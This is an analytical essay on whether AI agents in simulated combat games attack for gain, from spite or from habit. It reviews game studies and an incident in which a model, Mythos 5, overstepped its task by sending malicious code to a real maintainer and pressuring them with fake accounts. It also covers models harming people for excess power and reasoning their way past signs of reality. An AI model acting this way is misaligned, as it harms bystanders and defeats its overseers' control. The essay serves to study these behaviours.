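A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) supports part of the general argument without assuming particular goals. An agent that has been shut down stays shut down, while an active agent can reach many states. Among all the ways to rearrange a given set of rewards across these states, at least as many favor staying active as favor shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so counting the alternatives reveals little about its behavior. The same counting would imply that most agents prefer to enter a large network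 of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that they can never leave. Survival games largely avoid this dispute because their designers chose the reward, and anyone can calculate what it favors.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a weaker version of the argument. Power is useful for most possible goals, but in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing the agent's goals. Killing a rival, for example, removes a competitor, but in some worlds it also removes a trading partner or a possible mate. The first and third premises therefore need checking separately in each game.

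### Spite and habit

An agent with an aggressive disposition may value harming others for its own sake, or it may attack out of habit without valuing the result.

Spite means accepting a loss to make another worse off. *Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral evolution* (2018) gives a stricter definition from evolutionary game theory, in which the other's loss must be greater than one's own. Its example is a population of organisms that produce a toxin at some loss to themselves but can still benefit if the toxin kills their competitors. Behavior that looks spiteful in the short run may therefore benefit the organism in the long run.

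In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite by motive. An agent is spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. The definition includes a desire for revenge, but not punishment that serves only to deter.

Macé and colleagues describe four ways training might produce spite. If designers select whichever agent scores highest, lowering the others' scores helps an agent as much as raising its own, so harming others becomes a good proxy for success. The survival points at NeurIPS 2022 created this kind of incentive because they depended on how long a team lasted relative to the others. An agent might also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate at a loss to themselves, or by generalizing incorrectly from its training.

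An agent can also benefit from a commitment to revenge, because it is a less attractive target if others know that it values revenge, even when taking revenge leaves it worse off. Omohundro credits this idea to Carl Shulman and treats it as an exception to the rule that agents will want to keep their goals unchanged. An agent could add a taste for retribution to its goals because it benefits from having one. Instrumental and aggressive explanations of killing are therefore compatible in one respect, since a disposition to harm can have an instrumental origin.

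### Why attack counts can't decide

A simple model shows what a count of attacks leaves out. Let s be the weight that an agent places on a rival's losses:

value of an attack = attacker's gain + s × rival's loss

When s is 0, the agent values only its own apples, and when s is 1, it values an apple the rival loses as much as one it gains. In a two-player zero-sum game, the rival's loss equals the agent's gain, so the value of an option becomes (1 + s) × the agent's gain. Raising s therefore scales the value of every option equally and changes no decision. For example, in a wrestling match that somebody must win, a spiteful agent would fight the same way as a self-interested one.

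Gathering comes close to this when apples are scarce, because the two agents eat the whole supply between them whatever happens. In the removal calculation's example, with 0.4 apples per step and a 25-step removal, an agent that attacks ends up with an average of 1.5 more apples than if it had kept eating, and its rival ends up with 1.5 fewer. The table, which ignores discounting, compares this world with two others.

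| World | Attacker's gain | Rival's loss | Value if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce apples (0.4 per step) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Scarce apples, with a charge of 2 per attack | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Plentiful apples (1.2 per step) | −2.5 | 6.25 | 3.75 |

Both kinds of agent attack in the first world, but only the spiteful one attacks in the other two. A high attack rate under scarcity therefore fits either explanation, and a low rate does not rule out spite, because a spiteful agent may avoid attacking a rival that can shoot back.

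Leibo and colleagues' agents fired more in worlds where apples were scarcer, as expected if they attacked to get more apples. This is good evidence about why training produced attacks, but weak evidence about what a trained agent would do if attacking no longer brought a reward, because each pair of agents learned in only one world.

### Four tests

An experimenter can find out by training agents where attacking increases their reward and then changing the rules. The table lists four possible changes to Gathering and the expected result of each if the agent can detect it.

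| Change | Agent that attacks for gain | Spiteful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the benefit: let the rival return at once | Stops | Continues if a hit still hurts the rival |
| Charge for attacking | Stops once the charge exceeds the gain | Continues up to a higher charge |
| Offer a free escape: open a second room with plenty of apples and no rival | Leaves | Stays near the rival, or comes back to attack it |
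| Make the target harmless: the rival can neither shoot nor eat | Stops | Continues if a hit still hurts the rival |

The last change has two parts because an agent may kill a rival either to get more apples or to avoid being shot. Even if a rival can't shoot, killing it still leaves more apples for the agent.

Without retraining, removing the benefit of an attack can reveal an agent's motive only if the agent can detect the change. Leibo and colleagues' memoryless network can detect only what is in its current view. If an experimenter stops training and sets the removal time to zero, so that a shot no longer takes a rival out of the game, the view just before a shot looks the same as it always did and the network fires as before. It would do this whether it had learned to shoot for apples or had been rewarded for hurting rivals, so its continued attacks are not evidence of either motive.

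With retraining, the network can learn that its shots no longer help, but the training signal may be weak. Suppose an agent eats 0.5 apples per step among plentiful apples. At a discount factor of 0.99, its expected return is 50. A wasted shot delays eating by one step, which lowers the return to 49.5. This 1% difference is easily lost in the network's estimation errors, so useless attacks could persist through much further training. A penalty of five apples per shot would widen the gap to 5.5, or 11%. It is therefore better to combine removing the benefit of attacks with penalizing them.

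If attacking reduces an agent's reward, enough retraining should suppress the attacks whatever the agent valued at the start. Their disappearance therefore doesn't prove that the agent never valued harm, though how quickly they fade indicates how strongly reward was maintaining them.

Agents that can adjust without retraining allow a cleaner test. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) ran such a test of helping in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*. A tall agent could pick fruit from trees and eat any of it, while a short agent could digest only yellow fruit and often needed the tall one to fetch it. The researchers put a strip of desert between the yellow fruit and the other kind, so that helping took the tall agent away from its own food, and widened the strip to increase the sacrifice. The agents' networks had a memory, which let them respond to new widths after training. As the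 desert widened, agents trained with a reward that included the other's welfare cut back less on helping than more self-interested agents did.

Mao and colleagues include a control that any combat version of their test would also need. An agent that keeps helping no matter what it gives up may simply be insensitive to losses, so they also require it to respond to losses in morally neutral tasks. In a combat version, an experimenter could widen the desert between an agent and its rival and, in separate trials, the desert between the agent and an apple. If the agent crossed a wide desert to attack but not to eat, that would suggest it valued the attack itself.

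*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) provides a further control, from work on simulated psychological disorders. Prasad trained some agents to avoid a risky route by penalizing them when threats were in view, and trained others with penalties of the same size and frequency but unrelated to the threats. The first group always avoided the risky route, while the others avoided it at most 20% of the time. The equivalent in Gathering would be to give an agent the extra apples that attacking used to bring, whether or not it attacks. This would break the link between attack and reward without making the agent hungrier, since hunger could itself change its behavior.

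### What the game studies have tested

None of the combat studies described so far trained agents to fight, removed the payoff for fighting, and then reported attack rates both with and without retraining. Leibo and colleagues came close, because the matches they used to calculate payoffs would have shown whether aggressive policies trained in harsh worlds kept firing when apples were plentiful. However, the paper reports the payoffs from those matches, not the firing rates.

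In Perolat and colleagues' commons game, agents that were still learning started tagging each other again once apples ran short, which favors the view that agents attack because it pays. But the shots they had given up earlier were random, so they had not dropped an established habit of attacking.

*Survival at Any Cost?* placed four copies of a language model in a game where each had to last 13 turns and used one unit of power per turn. In the moderate and abundant settings, every agent started with enough power to survive, so none needed to do harm. Agents could still take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid, after reading a warning that this took power from hospitals and homes. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never did so in any setting, but scarcity substantially increased the harm done by nearly half of the 11 models.

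In the worst run with abundant resources, four agents tapped the grid 36 times and took 360 units of power, when they needed at most 52. Survival can't explain taking that much, but the agents may have wanted only the extra power and not the harm, since every tap gave them power. Testing them with a grid that harmed people and supplied no power would show whether they wanted the harm itself.

At least one language model has given up points to harm an opponent. *neuralFOMO* (2025) describes a game in which Qwen-3-30B began by cooperating, then gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score after the opponent made an aggressive move. The paper calls this spite, but if the model expected more rounds, it may have been trying to discourage further aggression, and a single exchange can't rule that out. Repeating the choice in an announced final round would remove that motive.

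### A habit that outlives its payoff

The first hard case came from psychologists' experiments on rats, described in *Predictive representations* (2024). A rat learns to press a lever for food and then eats until it is full. The experimenter then measures whether it keeps pressing when no food follows. After moderate training, rats press less, which suggests that they were pressing to get the food. After extensive training, they often keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

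An agent that keeps shooting after the payoff has gone may be acting out of habit, like the overtrained rat. Leibo and colleagues say that their learning method is a leading candidate for a theory of habit learning in animals, and that their model covers only the part of cooperative behavior that arises "by habit".

Defenders of the dispositional account can reply that an agent that attacks regardless of the payoff is dangerous whether or not it values anything, and that removing the scarcity that first made it attack will not make it safe. This is a good reason to count persistent habits as aggressive dispositions, but it does not show that the agent wants its rival to suffer.

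The best argument on the other side is that a habit depends on familiar cues, whereas an agent with a preference will find new ways to satisfy it. In Gathering, a rival appears as a red square. If changing its color stopped the attacks, the agent was probably responding to the color. If the experimenter disabled the beam and the agent began blocking its rival's path to the apples, even though there were plenty for both, a preference for harm would be much more plausible. No such result exists for these agents, and agents with such simple networks are more likely to have a habit than a preference.

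Agents can also persist in a behavior because they lack information. In another of Prasad's experiments, agents received a shock on a tile along the short route to their goal and learned to take a long detour. They kept taking the detour after Prasad removed the shock, but agents that had learned to collect a harmful bonus stopped once the bonus was removed. This is probably because an agent that avoids a tile never discovers that it has become safe, while one that keeps trying to collect a bonus soon finds that it no longer comes. The avoidant agents recovered when Prasad gradually exposed them to the situation they had avoided.

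Attacks motivated by fear could persist for the same reason, since an agent that always shoots first never learns that its neighbor has become harmless. If attacks continue during retraining, the experimenter should disable the agent's weapon for a while, let it live beside the harmless neighbor, and then give the weapon back. An agent that had attacked only out of fear would probably have less reason to start again.

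### A means that became a reward

The agents in capture the flag raise a different problem because their training had two levels. A tag was only a means of winning at the outer level, but the agents' internal reward at the inner level made a tag count even if it did nothing for the team.

The two levels can conflict under Quake's default points, which some comparison agents in Jaderberg and colleagues' experiments used as rewards. Without discounting, seven useless tags at 1 point each are worth more than one capture at 6 points. Thorstad describes a similar result in a simpler game, where an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests once keys were common. Thorstad thinks that broader training makes such mistakes less likely and that many of the known examples involve very simple systems.

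Those who think the agents have an aggressive disposition can argue that a motive's origin doesn't settle what it is now. Human vengefulness probably arose because it deterred attackers, yet Macé and colleagues cite evidence that people take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. The capture-the-flag networks also learned to predict their total internal reward, including reward for tags, so training gave them more than a reflex triggered by seeing an opponent.

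Those who favor the instrumental explanation can answer that the outer level of training constrained the reward. An agent that chased useless tags instead of flags would lose matches and might then have to copy a better agent's rewards. Useless tagging could persist only to the extent that it caused few losses.

Valuing tags is also different from valuing harm. If an opponent is far from home while its flag is in danger, a tag that sends it back to base may help it return in time to defend. An agent that valued tags would still shoot, while one that valued harm would hold its fire. The internal reward was designed to reinforce the tag itself, whatever its effect on the opponent, so the agents are better described as pursuing tags than as spiteful. A researcher could test whether they pursued tags for their own sake by checking whether they keep tagging late in a match that one team can no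 longer lose, when a tag has no effect on the result.

### An explanation that may not be the cause

Language models, unlike the other agents, can state a reason for attacking. In Masumori and Ikegami's test, one agent wrote that it was "forced to attack" by low energy, and added, "No hard feelings." It had also noted that its neighbor had already attacked it. Hunger, self-defense and retaliation would each explain the attack, and the agent's account doesn't establish how much each contributed.

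There are two reasons to take such explanations seriously. Each agent was prompted to describe its thoughts before choosing an action. A language model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so the stated reason could have influenced the attack, unlike an excuse composed afterwards. The explanations also fit the situation, since the agents were running out of energy.

However, every trial began with the same low energy, yet GPT-4o attacked less often when the prompt called the situation a game. If that difference is more than chance, low energy can't be the only cause. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the behavior reflects real goals or sophisticated pattern matching.

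Peaceful statements should be read with the same caution. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models understand morality well enough to avoid such plans. That may be right, but GPT-4o was also the model that attacked most often in Masumori and Ikegami's test. The two situations differ greatly, and Thorstad asked the model for an opinion, whereas Masumori and Ikegami had it choose an action.

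Experimenters can test an agent's stated reason for attacking by changing the conditions it refers to. They could give the agent ample energy and make a kill yield none. If it still attacked and wrote that it had no other way to survive, the explanation would be false. They could also replace the agent's written thoughts with a note that its energy is sufficient, or not ask for thoughts at all. If the attack rate stayed the same in both cases, the written reason probably did not cause the attacks.

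## What simulated combat can show about conflict between advanced AI systems

These games show that an agent can learn to hurt others even though nobody rewards it for doing so. They also support some stronger claims about how conditions affect behavior, of the kind "longer removal times lead to more attacks." They offer almost no basis for the strongest kind of conclusion, a forecast of how often advanced AI systems will fight one another.

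### Harm that nobody rewarded

In the apple games of Leibo and colleagues and of Perolat and colleagues, agents learned to shoot each other even though a hit earned the shooter nothing. Either result is enough to refute the idea that an AI system will harm others only if someone trains it to.

One objection is that the designers gave the agents a weapon, so the agents were bound to fire the beam by accident and could then learn what it was good for. The hide-and-seek experiments by Baker and colleagues partly answer this objection. Those agents had boxes and ramps but no weapon, and in the game about food the hiders still disabled the seekers by walling them into a corner.

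The agents in these games, unlike language models, also had only reward to guide them. But three of the eight language models that Masumori and Ikegami tested attacked a neighbor as well, though the prompt had listed killing as an option.

### Which changes raise or lower fighting

Showing whether a rule increases or decreases conflict requires a comparison that changes only that rule. The best examples are Leibo and colleagues' tests in Gathering, where greater scarcity, longer removal times and more weight on future rewards each raised the attack rate. Whether results like these carry over to another setting depends on why each change had its effect.

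In Gathering, agents that give more weight to future rewards fight more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, instead lists caring more about the future among the traits that have improved cooperation in social dilemmas. The two findings are compatible because the effect of patience depends on whether agents can destroy the supply they share. Apples in Gathering grow back whatever the agents do, so a patient agent gains more from a rival's absence. Where taking too much can destroy the supply, a patient agent also has more to lose by being greedy.

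Scarcity has a similar problem, since it hardly changed the share of actions that were attacks in Pasichnyk's Survival Arena. The claim most likely to transfer is the more general one that agents trained on a reward will attack more when removing a rival brings them more of that reward. Theory already predicts this, but the experiments show that simple trial and error is enough for agents to learn this behavior.

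### What designers supply and leave out

Designers provide the weapons, usually with little or no penalty for using them, and in many games they also require a loser, as in sumo, where one agent has to leave the ring. Hammond and colleagues would not count such a contest as conflict, because it is zero-sum. They use the word only for situations in which the parties' interests partly overlap, and apply it to any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. Their definition includes five language-model agents stripping an orchard bare without attacking each other, which a count of attacks would miss.

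Destruction has little lasting effect in these worlds, because every agent is alive again when the next game starts. A fight between deployed AI systems could damage property and hurt bystanders, and the systems' owners would have reason to prevent it. But these consequences may not always deter conflict. Hammond and colleagues point out that software is easy to duplicate, so the prospect of losing one copy might deter an AI system less than the prospect of death deters a person.

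Most of the trained agents also can't make an offer or sign a contract. They carry no reputation from one game to the next, and no court or police force governs them. Adding all this could make the worlds gentler, but agents that can communicate can also threaten each other. Hammond and colleagues include coercion and extortion among the forms that AI conflict might take. An agent that makes a successful threat gets what it wants without attacking, so the attack rate would not reflect the threat.

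The fishing game Rehm studied is one of the few with binding law, and the agents mostly used it to regulate fishing. Limits on catches made up 47% of their 2,171 proposals, and voters passed about a third of those. Another 30% were welfare measures. Proposals that visibly removed a named member were less common and almost never passed. The result shows that language models don't turn first to removing a rival when they have other tools. It can't show that law replaces violence, because these agents had no weapons.

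### Why rational parties fight

*Rationalist explanations for war*, by the political scientist Fearon (1995), offers a way to check which causes of conflict a game can contain. Fearon asks why wars happen even though fighting brings losses and risks, so that under very broad conditions there is some settlement both sides would prefer.

Suppose two parties, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a fight with probability *p*, and fighting would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. Both sides prefer a peaceful division to a fight if:

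p − a < A's share < p + b

If two agents, A and B, fight over 100 apples, each with an even chance of winning them all and each losing 10 apples by fighting, each can expect to gain 40 apples on average. Both would do better with any split that gives A between 40 and 60 apples. An explanation of war between rational parties has to show why they fail to agree on such a split.

Fearon finds essentially two mechanisms. One is private information. Each side knows its own strength or resolve better than the other does, and has an incentive to exaggerate it to get a better deal. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal exists but at least one side can't credibly promise to keep it. A third candidate is a prize that can't be divided, but Powell (2006) argues that this is also a commitment problem. The parties could avoid fighting by drawing lots for the prize, with odds that match their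 chances in a war, but the loser might then fight anyway.

The survival games have almost none of the private information that Fearon describes. In Neural MMO an agent sees its neighbor's health, food and water, so much of what decides a fight is visible. The neighbor's policy is hidden, but neither agent can gain by bluffing about it because neither can make a demand. More information can even increase violence. Knowing a rival's strength helps a negotiator find an acceptable deal, but it can also help an attacker find a weak target, as it probably did in the game of Bhandary and colleagues.

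Apples and food can be divided among agents, but some prizes are indivisible because designers made them so. In Pommerman, only one player can be the last survivor, and the rules provide no way to draw lots for the win.

In the versions of Gathering that are Prisoner's Dilemmas, the agents fail to reach an arrangement that would be better for both, partly because they can't propose it. Fearon asked why parties that can negotiate still fight, and a fight between agents that can't negotiate doesn't help answer that question.

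### Where striking first wins

Defenders of the games can reasonably reply that a commitment problem can arise without diplomacy, whenever any promise of peace would be worth breaking. *Causes of War*, a university lecture (Slantchev, 2005), applies the idea to preemptive war, where each side attacks for fear that the other will strike first.

Suppose that whoever strikes first wins with probability *f*, and that a fight costs each side *c*, measured as a share of the prize. A surprise attack is then worth f − c to either party. A division can satisfy both only if 2(f − c) is no more than 1, which means:

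c ≥ f − ½

If the first striker wins 60% of the time, peace can hold as long as the harm each side suffers from fighting is equal to at least a tenth of the prize's value. If the first striker wins 90% of the time, the harm must equal at least four-tenths. In the 2019 Neural MMO, a melee attack could kill in one hit at no loss to the attacker, so two agents standing side by side could not have kept a truce even if they had been able to agree on one. They could stay out of each other's reach, an option that rivals in the real world may not have.

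Some games also contain the conditions for preventive war, in which a party attacks now because its rival will be stronger later and can't promise not to use that strength. In later versions of Neural MMO, for example, agents grew stronger by fighting. Singling out rivals that are growing stronger would be a sign of preventive war, but nobody has reported whether agents do this.

Slantchev adds "costs of peace" to the list of causes. The small penalty per step in MAgent's mass battles is a crude version of these, since an army that stays out of range keeps incurring it.

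These cases support the claim that if advanced AI systems have weapons that favor the first strike and no way to make binding commitments, skill at negotiation won't remove the incentive to attack. The second condition may not hold. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems could make commitments that people can't, for instance by letting others inspect their code, but they describe most results in this area as theoretical.

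### Simulated and real targets

An agent might also attack in a game because it is a game. The agents in Gathering cannot distinguish the game from reality, since they have never encountered anything else. Language models do have a concept of simulation, and calling a situation a game can affect how they act. In Masumori and Ikegami's test, however, GPT-4o attacked less often when the prompt did so.

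Evidence from outside the survival games comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It called the people it was targeting "personas". AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

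*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, AISI, October 2026) examined whether the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. The researchers returned to the point before the model submitted the code and edited the summary of earlier work that it relies on in long tasks. Up to 16 edits stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. The model then continued from there, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions.

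After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it kept attacking. With all 16 edits, it continued to prepare or carry out an attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three of 25.

Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning. The model's bad arguments all favored the conclusion that let it proceed. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also keep such a file. Anthropic found a similar bias in separate incidents, in which Claude models tended to disregard or misread signs that they were on the real internet.

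This weakens one reason for dismissing simulated misconduct, that a model would behave better if it knew the target was real. But it is little evidence about survival games, because the maintainer was not a rival. The maintainer wanted nothing that the model needed and posed no threat to it, so the model had nothing to gain from the maintainer's removal. It was using a bystander's project to reach its goal, whereas agents in survival games attack competitors for food or safety.

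The test's design further limits what it can show. The attack was already under way when each replay began, so the experiment measured how readily the model would stop an attack, not whether it would start one. The facts about the maintainer appeared in a working summary, and a model might give the same facts more weight if they were in its instructions. The replays were simulated, so they show how a model responds to text stating that a target is real. Other models also behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, although Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it more often recognized a test of its alignment. They state that their findings cover cybersecurity challenges and provide no evidence of how far the behavior extends to other situations.

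### How often advanced systems would fight

The same incident illustrates how poorly a rate measured in one setting predicts the rate in another. The table shows four measurements of Mythos 5, including one from a larger evaluation in which Järviniemi and colleagues placed models in 100 simulated hacking challenges.

| Setting | What the researchers counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original test with internet access | Unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations | 9 of 43 (21%) |
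| 100 simulated challenges, each starting after failed attempts | Attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |
| Replay from just before the attack, with 16 edits | Continuing the attack | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| The same replay with "DO NOT ATTACK" added | Continuing the attack | 3 of 25 (12%) |

The figures use different measures, so they are not directly comparable. But they all concern one model on closely related tasks, and anyone who had seen only one figure would have predicted the others badly. The rate of attempted delivery ranged from 0% to 60% across the eight models in the simulated challenges.

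Survival games are further removed from any real deployment. To predict how often AI systems will fight, we need to know how often they will meet in circumstances where fighting could benefit one of them, and how often those meetings will turn into fights. A game might help us estimate the second. But the designer sets the first by placing two armies on one field, so the game can't show how often deployed systems will have opposed interests and the means to hurt each other.

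Even good knowledge of the causes of war might not be enough to explain why a particular war happened. *War Is in the Error Term*, a political science reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

Akkil and colleagues are more hopeful about prediction. Their five simulated towns had visibly diverged within the first week, so they think early data could provide warning of how a long run will end. It may well be possible to predict the rest of a run from its beginning, but predicting one population's behavior from another's is harder. The Grok agents, for example, behaved differently in their own town than in the mixed one.

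### How far researchers extrapolate

Hammond and colleagues mostly use game experiments to show what can happen. They cite hide-and-seek as an example of competition producing capabilities nobody planned. Like Macé and colleagues, they consider it plausible that competitive training could select for spite, as well as for aggression and vengefulness. But their list of largely unanswered questions includes whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict.

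They link Leibo and colleagues' early games to "complex dynamics of trust and retaliation", but the experiments don't support this, because the agents in Gathering had no memory and could not have known whom to trust or punish. Their evidence from language models is more relevant. In one simulated crisis they describe, AI agents controlled eight nations, and all five models tested showed some form of escalation even from a neutral start.

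*Institutional AI* (2026) makes a much stronger claim. It treats conflict as a direct consequence of agents maximizing their own utility, and concludes that under certain conditions they will inevitably drift toward harmful behavior if it benefits them, whatever their safety training. This describes the agents in Gathering well, because only reward shaped them. For language models, "inevitably" goes beyond the evidence. Most of the models in Masumori and Ikegami's test left their neighbor alone while they starved, and Akkil and colleagues recorded no crime in their all-Claude town. A defender could answer that the incentives were too weak or the runs too short, but would then need to specify how strong an incentive has to be.

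Critics of extrapolating from these systems point out that they are simple, as Thorstad does when discussing agents that learn the wrong goal. Hammond and colleagues similarly concede that one remedy, teaching agents to reward one another for cooperating, had worked in relatively simple games but had not yet transferred to language models when they wrote. But they do not expect greater capability alone to solve the problem. Better communication should help agents that share a goal, though agents with different goals may use it to conceal information or press an advantage.

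Järviniemi and colleagues, however, warn against discounting simulations too heavily. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when a model states that its surroundings are simulated, because models have made this claim wrongly while acting on real people. Good behavior in a simulation is harder to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated challenges, while newer Claude models, which attacked far less, considered this possibility much more often. Their restraint could reflect better alignment or better detection of tests.

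Hammond and colleagues see the central difficulty as a trade-off between making a simulation faithful enough to predict real behavior and keeping it simple enough to analyze. They suggest working in a narrow domain and training small language models to stand in for larger ones. They also call for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. For combat, such a study would have to compare how often the same agents interfere with one another in deployment and in a simulation of the same task.
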